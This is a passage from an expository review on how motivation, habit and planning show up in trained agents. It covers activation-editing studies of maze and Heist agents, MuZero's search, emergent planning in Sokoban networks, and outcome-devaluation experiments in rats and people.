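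Mini and colleagues gave two replies. The first is that the cheese-tracking channels don't all do the same job. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel may therefore trigger a cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions. If so, the channels carry location information, but how the network divides that information among them is already part of how it pursues cheese.

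In their second reply, the researchers define "cheese-seeking motivation" as whatever part of the calculation attracts the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese. By this definition, changing where the mouse locates the cheese does change its motivation. They add that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that are not themselves motivational, so each part can be expected to look like mere information on its own.

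The reader agreed that motivation must consist of simpler operations but still thought the distinction mattered for control. Giving a simple agent a false belief about the cheese has a predictable effect, the reader argued, but editing the beliefs of an agent that makes complicated plans would not reliably make it put all the red balls in a blue basket. That would require changing whatever plays the role of its values. The respondent agreed and said the project was more about how learned motivations are structured than about controlling advanced systems.

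Several of the study's own results favour the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. The vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector does not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese, though an increase in motivation should have some effect, at least when the mouse isn't already certain to go. The belief interpretation would explain this result, because if the vector represents the presence of cheese in a certain place, adding it gives the network no new information.

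The first reply still has some merit because it suggests where to look for a motivation. The belief interpretation explains why the mouse goes to a false location, but not why it so often goes to the corner when channel 55 correctly registers the cheese. Something later in the network must determine how much influence the cheese's location has, and that is a better candidate for the strength of a drive. A direct test would keep the location information the same and change only its influence. Setting all of channel 55 to zero slightly weakened the pursuit of cheese without other obvious effects, but that could be because the cheese became harder to locate.

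*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* comes closer to changing what an agent pursues. Its agent, a transformer with about five million parameters, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which it gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The researcher first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal by training simple classifiers to predict, from its activations, what it would next collect or make. These classifiers did no better than ones that used only the agent's observations, and editing the activations based on the trained classifiers did not redirect the agent.

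The researcher then trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows. Copying the 500 to 50,000 most-changed parameters into the original agent was enough for it to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Copying the parameters for two rewards together usually made the agent pursue both. This changed how the agent used its observations, not the observations themselves, as expected from a change of motivation.

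However, the new parameters came from further training, so they may not correspond to a motivation the original agent had. The researcher interprets them as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, rather than redirecting a general ability to plan. An activation edit can send the mouse to many squares, whereas each set of copied parameters in Craftax promoted one kind of outcome.

### Where the wrong turn begins

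Later work on the mouse's network examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the output. It compared the network's activity in two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Any part of the network that distinguished the two routes had to show different activity in the two mazes. The activations in channel 121 added up to about 37 when the way to the cheese was up and about 2 when it was right.

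In mazes with the cheese in the training region, a total above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. This was no longer true when the cheese was elsewhere, but the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes with a total that high, and usually missed the cheese as a result. Another channel had the same relationship to going right. In 100 mazes where that channel was highly active and the cheese lay outside the training region, the mouse went right 98 times. The cheese was to the right in 33 of those mazes, and the corner was to the right in the other 65.

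The final layers seem to work the same way whether or not the cheese is in its usual region. They turn high activity in channel 121 into a move up, which was correct in training. The mistake arises earlier, when something activates the channel on the way to the corner even though the cheese is elsewhere.

To test whether channel 121 causes the wrong turns, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up seldom helps. The mouse then reached the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The change helped in about 16% of the mazes and hurt in about 4%. The channel is one cause of the error but far from the only one, since the mouse still missed the cheese nearly half the time.

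The researcher hypothesises that many such components each favour a direction and that the last layers combine them. The mouse goes to the cheese if the components favouring that direction have the greater total. This is close to the idea of drives adding to the logits, except that a single component can favour the way to the cheese in one maze and the way to the corner in another. The components would then not correspond to separate drives, even if the agent behaved as though two drives were competing. The researcher guesses that the network first learned to go to the corner and then adjusted towards the cheese, and that training ended before the old tendency had disappeared.

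### Blue key first

The cheese maze has one object to reach. A 2026 study used Heist, a related game in which an agent may have to collect three keys before it can reach a gem. The blue key opens the way to the green one, the green key to the red one, and the red key to the gem. The study used a small network with five convolutional layers, trained on this game for about 800 million steps until it almost always succeeded.

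The author then put the agent in the middle of a cross-shaped maze with the three keys and the gem in different arms. There were no locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first in 93% of trials. The objects' positions varied between trials, so a habit of going in one direction can't explain this.

In the cheese network, particular channels track the cheese. In the Heist network, the same channels respond to all four objects, but their level of activity depends on which one is present. This difference motivated a crude edit, adding a single number to every activation in a layer. The edit redirected the agent and left its ability to navigate largely intact. In a late layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The gem was harder to select, with a best result of 50% from an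 edit to the first layer.

Activations during ordinary play suggest why adding a number to them has this effect. At the start of a level, some channels have strongly negative activations in areas the agent has not yet visited. When the agent collects a key, the activations around that key's position rise to near zero. Over one level, the average in a single channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The author interprets the negative activity as suppressing later targets until the agent has dealt with the earlier ones. Raising all the activations makes the start of the level resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

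In another experiment, the author set the activations in some areas to zero. In every trial, the agent avoided those areas and went to whichever arm was left unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that negative activity only suppresses targets, because removing the suppression should make them more attractive. It fits better with the author's other description of negative activity as a marker for places the agent still has to visit, since zero activity would then mean the agent no longer needs to visit that area.

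The objection about beliefs applies here too. If raising the activations makes the network represent the blue key as already collected, the edit changes the agent's estimate of its progress in the game and could leave its order of preference unchanged. The agent would go to the green key because that is what it does once the blue one is gone.

The author also warns that the edits may not work through the process that normally selects a target. Adding a number to a whole layer produces combinations of activations that do not occur in ordinary play. In a related experiment that set single activations to chosen values, most successful edits needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Such edits can show what the network can do without showing what it usually does. Setting activations to zero is better evidence because zero is within the normal range. The author cannot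 fully explain why lowering the activations favours the red key, and in an earlier layer a small increase had that effect. Most of the results also come from one small network at one stage of its training.

The preference for the blue key doesn't depend on any of these edits, and it looks like a case of training history overriding present circumstances. In training, going to the blue key first was the only order that worked when all the locks were in place, so reward repeatedly strengthened it. The locks made this order necessary, but the agent had little opportunity to learn that, because keys came with locks. A policy that went to the blue key whenever it was there would have received as much reward as one that first checked whether anything was locked. With the locks removed, the agent still went to the blue key first, even though it no longer needed to.

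A fixed ranking would be a simple explanation. If blue ranks above green, green above red and red above the gem, the agent collects them in that order whether or not there are locks, and each key drops out of the ranking once the agent has it. But situation-weighted drives could produce the same order if seeing a blue key strongly activates the drive to pursue it and the presence of locks has little effect. Even an agent that evaluates plans might do this if it wrongly predicted that it could not get the gem without the keys.

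Distance could help distinguish these explanations. In the cheese maze, the mouse's choice changed with the length of the path, although it had also learned a tendency from regularities in its training. The Heist agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. If the other 7% were mostly trials in which another object was much closer, the agent's ranking would be less fixed than it appears. If these exceptions were equally common at every distance, it would be better to describe the agent as following a fixed order with some randomness in its moves.

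## Agents that plan before they act

The Heist agent kept collecting a blue key it no longer needed, but its choices did not show whether it had compared routes first. Other agents do compare courses of action, because their designers built a search into them. In these agents, we can calculate how much a learned habit and a prediction of results each influence a single move.

### Search with a learned model

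MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to play three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. MuZero learns three functions. The first turns what the agent observes into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state, so the agent can try out several moves in a row without making them. The third takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The hidden states don't have to depict the board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions.

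Before each real move, MuZero runs a number of simulations, 800 in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each one follows imagined moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. It then estimates the value of that position and adds the result to a running average for every imagined action on the way there. At each step of a simulation, the search picks the action with the highest score. In slightly simplified form, the score is

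$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the action's average value so far, which MuZero rescales to between 0 and 1. $P$ is the prior, the probability that the network gives the action before any search. The search has tried this action $n$ times from this position, and it has tried all actions a total of $N$ times. The constant $c$ sets how much the prior counts. In the full rule, $c$ grows slowly with $N$, from 1.25 at the start to 1.255 when $N$ is 100.

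The prior is the closest thing in MuZero to a habit, since it reflects which actions training has made likely in similar positions. Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0.3, while a less familiar but better one has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.6. This example uses $c = 1.25$ and $N = 1$, with neither action tried, because the bonus would be zero at $N = 0$. The familiar action scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.30 and the better one scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.85, so the search tries the familiar action first. MuZero actually gives untried actions a value of 0, which makes the familiar action's early lead even larger.

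If $N$ is 100, and the search has tried the familiar action 40 times and the better one 60 times, the familiar action scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 10/41 = 0.54, and the better one scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 10/61 = 0.64. The priors are the same as before, but dividing by the number of visits has shrunk both bonuses, so the better action's higher value now outweighs the familiar action's larger bonus.

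The counts of 40 and 60 only illustrate the formula. If the search follows the rule from the first simulation and the two values never change, the visits divide as follows.

| Simulations | Visits to the familiar action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 800 | 91 | 11% |

MuZero uses the score only to pick the next imagined move. It chooses its real move based on how often the search visited each action. While gathering experience in Atari, it picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts raised to a power that increases from 1 to 4 over training. With 50 simulations, the agent in this example would take the familiar action 38% of the time early in training and 12% late in training, even if the prior and the values stayed the same.

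*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains this gradual loss of influence. It proves that the visit shares approximate the policy that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. This objective is close to the KL-penalized one for language models, except that the divergence runs in the opposite direction and the penalty's weight falls as simulations accumulate. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that the best policy under this objective gives all actions equal scores. In the example, the two scores are nearly equal after 100 simulations, at about 0.63 each.

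A habit can also limit what the search considers. An action with a prior of zero gets no bonus and starts with a value of zero, so the search will not try it, however good it is, unless something else raises its prior, such as the random noise MuZero mixes into the prior during training on board games. Pope's two ingredients, a tendency to come up with certain plans and a preference among them, correspond roughly to $P$ and $Q$.

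### Plans that become habits

Search also changes the prior, because MuZero trains the prior to match the visit shares from the search. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), search improves the training targets, and training on them improves later searches. If the search keeps favouring the better action in the example, that action's prior rises from 0.2, and eventually the agent will take it without needing to search.

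Schrittwieser and colleagues found that their trained agent played Atari well with a single simulation, which means choosing moves by the prior alone. More simulations, up to about 100, improved its play slightly. In Go, by contrast, the agent kept improving with searches of up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. The same move in Atari may therefore come from a search during the game or from a habit learned from earlier searches.

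Even when an agent searches, its success may not come from picking the best plan at the end. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) studied agents that use a learned model to score possible sequences of actions. Widening the search and planning again during the task both raised success, but after a wide search, using the score to choose among the remaining candidates made little difference. Which helped more, wider search or repeated planning, depended on the task. In Push-T, a single plan from 9,000 scored sequences succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for repeated planning with 1,920 sequences in total. In PointMaze, repeated planning did better, by 89.6% to 77.1%.

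An agent that replans after each move can correct a poor choice before it does much harm, so a high success rate in a task that seems to need foresight is weak evidence that the agent compares plans accurately.

### What counts as planning

MuZero plans because engineers gave it a model and a search procedure, which the maze and Heist agents lacked. Reinforcement learning that uses no explicit model of the environment is called model-free, and psychologists draw a related contrast between model-based and model-free choice in animals and people. Whether model-free training can still produce an agent that plans depends on what happens inside the network. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it sometimes can. In the paper's theoretical setup, an agent can take steps that change only its own internal state, and reward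 reinforces those steps when they lead to a better choice of action.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's three-layer network runs three times, or three "ticks", before each move and keeps some of its activity from one move to the next. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it had trained on.

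Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. The usual definition in reinforcement learning also requires an explicit model of the environment, which would rule out this agent. They don't require one, as long as the agent predicts consequences somehow.

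The researchers tested each of these conditions inside the network, because good play doesn't show that the agent meets them. The agent also solves more of the harder levels if the researchers make it stand still for a few steps first, but a set of complicated learned rules might benefit from the extra processing too.

### Reading the plan

To test whether the agent forms plans, Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square of the board, one kind of probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction used only the 32 activations in one layer that correspond to that square.

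The researchers scored the probes by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. In the second layer, the scores for the four directions were 0.91 to 0.93 for box pushes and 0.82 to 0.83 for the agent's own moves. A probe given one square of the board instead of the network's activations scored 0 for most directions, but this is a weak comparison because a single square reveals little about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe were given a three-by-three patch, the scores for box pushes were 0.93 to 0.94 from the activations and 0.40 to 0.42 from the board. The activations therefore contained much more information about the future than the nearby squares did.

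The plan resembles a map with arrows on it more than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many parameters, but they did only modestly better than probes given the board.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The route looked short, but the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent couldn't have got behind it or reached another box. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, a wall appeared partway through and blocked the obvious route, and the agent formed a new plan, although walls never moved in training. This resembles the case of the blocked passage, which distinguishes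 agents that evaluate plans from those drawn to whatever is near. But these are selected examples from levels the researchers designed by hand, so they don't show how often the agent revises a bad plan.

A broader measurement supports these findings. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later moves more accurately over those ticks. This improvement first appeared early in training, at about the same time as the agent began solving extra levels after waiting.

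### Replacing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans influence behaviour by changing them and watching what the agent did. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted the change as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. As a control, they repeated the test with patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

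| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: control | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The test used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For the agent's own route, the control results varied widely between untrained probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points in the third layer. Some arbitrary disturbances evidently sent the agent the long way quite often. The third-layer result for boxes is clearer because the controls there almost always failed.

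These results meet the third condition. They also answer part of the worry about beliefs and motivations raised by the cheese channels. The edit changed which route the agent expected to take, and the agent then completed the solution that way. Its goal was still to get all four boxes onto targets.

Bush and colleagues found similar signs in two agents with different numbers of layers and ticks, and preliminary signs in a more common type of network and in a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

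### How the plan grows

Probes can detect a plan without showing what produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the mechanism in another Sokoban network with the same basic design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold the plan, and called these path channels. Many represent a single direction. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will go right.

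The network starts a plan at both ends by activating path channels next to the boxes and the targets. Small tables of weights, called kernels, then extend these pieces of path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they link each push to the square where the box will end up. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

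Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels spread these back along the path, weakening it square by square until an alternative can replace it. In one level, the search back from a target continued upwards through a junction, turned right at a wall and then ran into a second wall. The negative activation spread back to the junction, and the path that left it in another direction grew until it reached the box. When the researchers made the activations at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They then tested the same change across 512 levels, wherever a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent moves, where negative activations also have other functions.

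If two workable paths start from the same square, the channels for their directions suppress each other, and the one with the stronger activation soon suppresses the other completely. The strongest tendency wins in a sense, but its strength at that moment depends on whether the path has met an obstacle or connected to a target, so a fixed ranking of the channels could not predict the winner. Something like a fixed preference does decide near-ties. The channel for pushing down reinforces itself more than the channel for pushing right, so down wins when the routes are otherwise equal.

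To check that path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information those channels held from one move to the next. This cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. They also found path channels, extension kernels and mutual suppression in four more networks trained from different random starting points. In the first network, the suppression emerged within the first 1% of training. Reward for solving puzzles was enough to turn a network with no built-in planner into one that extends and discards possible routes, at least with an architecture that suits the game.

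### A race between routes

Each step in this version of Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the network's kernels finish building it first. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the path channels do not encode the length of a path, so the network's planning is less like a comparison of penalties than the agent's behaviour suggests.

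In one test, the network started with two partly built plans for the same box. One route had 13 steps and the other had 7, but each lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, whose straight section had built up a stronger activation by the time both were complete. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter route.

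This bears on the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions. The network predicts whether a route will work and drops it if it won't. It doesn't seem to estimate how many steps each route would take and choose the shorter one. In ordinary levels the two procedures nearly always give the same result, which is presumably why training didn't replace one with the other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to value estimates because the activations spread positive and negative information along a path, but they regard the missing step penalty as a real difference between the trained network's values and the reward.

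Their account is also incomplete because it does not explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. On boards much larger than those in training, the activations fade before a path is complete. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 or 1.4 let the network solve some of these boards, which supports the explanation of how paths grow.

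### Fitting means and weighing ends

Both Sokoban agents adapt their plans to circumstances, finding a way round a new wall and changing which box goes to which target, but training fixed their goal. Each agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, and received 10 for finishing the level. All these rewards were for the same task, so the agents never had to decide whether to pursue something else.

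The common definition of planning in classical AI has the same limit, since it describes a search for actions that reach a given goal. A satnav, for example, will find a way round a closed road but keeps the same destination. A driver on her way to the cinema may also take a detour, but if she hears that her mother is ill, she may go to the hospital instead. A context-integrated goal requires the ability to both adjust the route and reconsider the destination.

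An agent can plan ahead without combining the values of its goals. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 3, a nut at 2 and the corner of the maze at 2. One route leads only to the cheese, and another passes the nut and ends in the corner. A mouse that plans only for the most valuable goal it can reach goes for the cheese. If it instead adds up the value of everything on each route, it takes the second route, which is worth 4 in total. If a wall blocks the usual way to the cheese but leaves a detour, both kinds of mouse can predict that the detour will work. Taking the detour is therefore evidence of planning, but it doesn't show how a mouse weighs its goals. Testing that requires a choice between one goal and several lesser ones that are worth more together.

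MuZero goes further than the Sokoban agents by weighing one outcome against another. Its search adds up the predicted reward along each path, so in an Atari game with several sources of points it can pass up a small gain now for a larger one later. However, the game's scoring fixes what each outcome is worth, and MuZero's high scores don't show how it would act if two outcomes that had always occurred together in training no longer did.

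The Sokoban results show that a fixed ranking of drives towards kinds of *action* is too simple, because the same agent will push the same box left or right depending on where each push leads. They don't rule out a fixed ranking of *ends*. To test for one, an experimenter would need an agent trained to have at least two separable ends. The experimenter would then vary how much of one end the agent must give up to get the other, while keeping the routes equally easy to find. If the agent always secured the same end first, however much of the other it lost, its planning would be serving a fixed order of ends.

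## Telling habit from goal-directed action

We can ask how an agent ranks its goals only if it acts toward goals, and it might only be repeating actions that earned reward before. Experimental psychologists distinguish goal-directed action from habit with a test called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to take an action that earns a reward, make the reward unwanted, and check whether the animal takes the action less often. They must check before the animal has any new experience of the action's results, because even a purely habitual animal will eventually stop an action that keeps turning out badly.

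### Working for food that has become disgusting

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. A common way to create such an aversion is to make a rat feel sick after eating. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

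In two experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the others. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the unpleasantness of the treatment can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned at the lever that pressing led to something nasty, because pressing no longer produced food. They seem to have combined what they had learned separately about which food pressing brings and how disgusting that food now is.

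After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing, according to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). Psychologists call the persistent pressing a habit, and think that the lever and the chamber trigger it regardless of the food's current value.

Whether rats act from habit depends on more than the length of training. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that complex tasks tend to keep rats goal-directed, while disrupting the prefrontal cortex makes them habitual. De Wit and colleagues add that rats stayed goal-directed even after extensive training if they could choose between two responses while learning. The effect of overtraining is also less certain than textbooks suggest. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* points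 out that animal researchers have not always replicated it.

### Trying to build a habit in people

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same shift in people and failed each time. In the first experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and another 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Avoidance responses fell by an average of 74% for that wrist and 2% for the other, and the extra practice made no significant difference to this gap. Two further experiments, one with loud noises and one with coins that lost their value, also found no reliable effect of longer practice.

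The last two experiments repeated a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, which had been the only one to show an effect of overtraining in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate one snack until they wanted no more, and then returned to the keys. In the first repeat, one group trained for one day and pressed about 1,900 times on average, while the other trained for three days and pressed about 8,600 times. Both groups cut back on pressing for the unwanted snack, with no significant difference between them.

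These failures don't show that people lack habits. Some participants in every experiment kept responding for devalued outcomes, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy adults may form habits but override them. They also say the training may have been too short, and cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average.

In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) had more success by running the experiment on people's phones. Participants could open an app at any time to dig for gold worth real money, at a small cost per visit. On the third or tenth day, they got a message that their warehouse was full, so gold they found for the rest of that day was worthless. In the researchers' fitted model, visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, but only to 23% and 28% in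 two groups with longer training. A separate index of how far each person adjusted did not show this difference. It averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long.

Other researchers who failed to replicate the snack study proposed that a single day of training already creates strong habits, so further training adds little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced food with money and made the devalued outcome a loss. Among 107 participants, longer training again had no effect, and most people stopped making the response that now lost them money. Habit-like responding was more common where the devaluation had been less effective, both in this experiment and in their reanalysis of the earlier data. So an agent that fails a devaluation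 test may be acting on a goal that the experimenter did not remove.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded habitually when forced to answer fast but acted on their goals when they had longer to prepare. Similarly, MuZero relies more on its prior when it has only a few simulations.

A related test keeps the reward just as desirable but changes whether the action produces it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used this test in three experiments, and people who had trained for three days cut back on the action as much as those who had trained less. The Heist agent faced a similar change when the locks disappeared, and it kept collecting the blue key.

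### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement-learning theory gives habits and goal-directed actions a mathematical form. A habit corresponds to a cached value, a stored number that records how well an action has turned out. In the simplest case, each reward $r$ moves the number for action $a$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r$:

$$Q_{\text{cached}}(a) \leftarrow Q_{\text{cached}}(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q_{\text{cached}}(a)\big)$$

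A goal-directed agent instead works out the value from a model, using the probability $P(s \mid a)$ that the action leads to each result $s$ and the present value $V(s)$ of that result:

$$Q_{\text{model}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, V(s)$$

Suppose a rat always gets a pellet worth 1 when it presses a lever, so pressing has a value of 1 under both methods. If sickness then changes the pellet's worth to −1, the model-based value of pressing becomes −1 at once. The cached value stays at 1 because it changes only when the rat presses and experiences the result. During a test without food, each press lowers the cached value a little, just as it would for a rat that still likes the pellets.

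An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning ahead. *Predictive representations* reviews agents that store predictions of where each action eventually leads, separately from the value of those places. Such an agent responds immediately when the pellets become disgusting, since it only has to multiply its stored predictions by the new values. But if someone rearranges the maze so that the same first turn leads elsewhere, those predictions are out of date. A devaluation test therefore checks whether an agent uses an outcome's current value, but an experimenter would need to change the route, for example by blocking a passage, to test whether the agent can work out a new one.

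*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that an animal with both kinds of value acts on whichever estimate is more certain. A model makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about a pellet changes the value of everything that leads to it. But calculating with a model takes a lot of work, and each step can introduce errors. Cached values are simple to use but need a lot of experience to become accurate.

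A made-up example shows why control might pass to habit. Suppose the less uncertain value controls the action. Let the uncertainty of the cached value after $n$ trials be $1/n$, and that of the model-based value be $1/(4n) + 0.05$, where 0.05 is calculation error that practice does not reduce. After 5 trials the uncertainties are 0.20 and 0.10, so the model-based value is in control. They are equal after 15 trials, and after 100 they are 0.01 and about 0.05, so the cached value is in control and the animal keeps pressing for food it no longer wants.

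On this account, neither habits nor goals always take priority. Whichever is more reliable controls behavior, and their reliability changes with experience. A rat's tendency to press could be equally strong before and after control switches from one to the other, but it would respond to different things.

### A reward after a rare transition

A standard devaluation test changes an outcome's value once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which values kept changing, so that every trial gives some evidence about how a person chooses. Each of 17 people made about 200 first-stage choices between two options, A and B. Option A usually led to one second-stage screen, say a green one, and B to a blue one, but in 30% of trials the option led to the other screen. Each screen offered a further choice between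 two options that sometimes paid money, and their chances of paying drifted slowly.

The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose every option has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. Someone chooses A, reaches the blue screen by a rare transition, picks an option there and wins a reward of 1. The value of that blue option rises to 0.75.

If the reward also directly reinforces the first choice, the cached value of A rises to 0.75 and B stays at 0.5. The person should choose A again. A person who uses a model of the task reaches the opposite conclusion, because the blue screen has become more valuable and B is the usual way to reach it:

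$$Q_{\text{model}}(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q_{\text{model}}(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

People might also use a mixture. As *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual formula, a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 combines the two values:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{model}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{cached}}(a)$$

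In the example, A's value exceeds B's by $0.25 - 0.35w$, so the person favours A if $w$ is below about 0.71 and B if it is higher. The table shows the chance of repeating A if choices follow a softmax over the values multiplied by 5.

| First choice led to | Cached only ($w=0$) | Mixture ($w=0.39$) | Model only ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, then reward | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Rare screen, then reward | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

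If participants chose by cached values alone, it would make no difference which screen led to the reward. They were more likely to repeat a rewarded choice, as expected from cached values, but the type of transition also affected their choices, as expected if they used a model. In the fits to individual participants, the median weight was 39% for model-based values and 61% for cached ones. Only 10 of the 17 participants showed the pattern expected from model use.

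The participants made their choices in a brain scanner. Earlier researchers had associated signals in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, only with cached values. Daw and colleagues found that these signals reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched the participants' choices. They conclude that the two forms of evaluation are more integrated than the theory of separate, competing systems implies.

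The weight on cached values is also a doubtful measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on a model in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, as expected, but reliance on cached values was unrelated to performance on the devaluation test. A person may repeat a choice that was just rewarded and still be sensitive to the outcome's value, unlike an overtrained rat.

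### A cue that reverses its pull

Past reward can also influence an action in ways that involve neither cached nor computed values. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats to avoid a cue that predicted an unpleasantly salty taste. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient. When the cue next appeared, it attracted the rats immediately, before they had tasted salt in their new condition.

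Laboratory rats almost never run short of salt, because their diet contains plenty of it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* emphasises that the reversal can occur in animals that have never been short of salt before, so past reward for approaching the cue in that state cannot explain it. The case differs from the usual picture in shard theory, in which a drive is strongest in situations like those where it earned reward.

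Berridge's explanation uses incentive salience, the power of a cue to attract an animal and make it want what the cue predicts. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that cues take on some of the attraction of the rewards they predict. Toates added that this attraction depends on the animal's current bodily state, so a cue for food attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one.

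*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* expresses the theory mathematically. In its simplest form, the present pull of a cue is

$$W = \kappa V$$

where $V$ is the value the animal has learned and $\kappa$ represents its bodily state. If $\kappa$ is 1 in the ordinary state, hunger might raise it to 2 and double the pull of a food cue, and a full stomach might lower it to near zero. Nothing about $V$ has to change.

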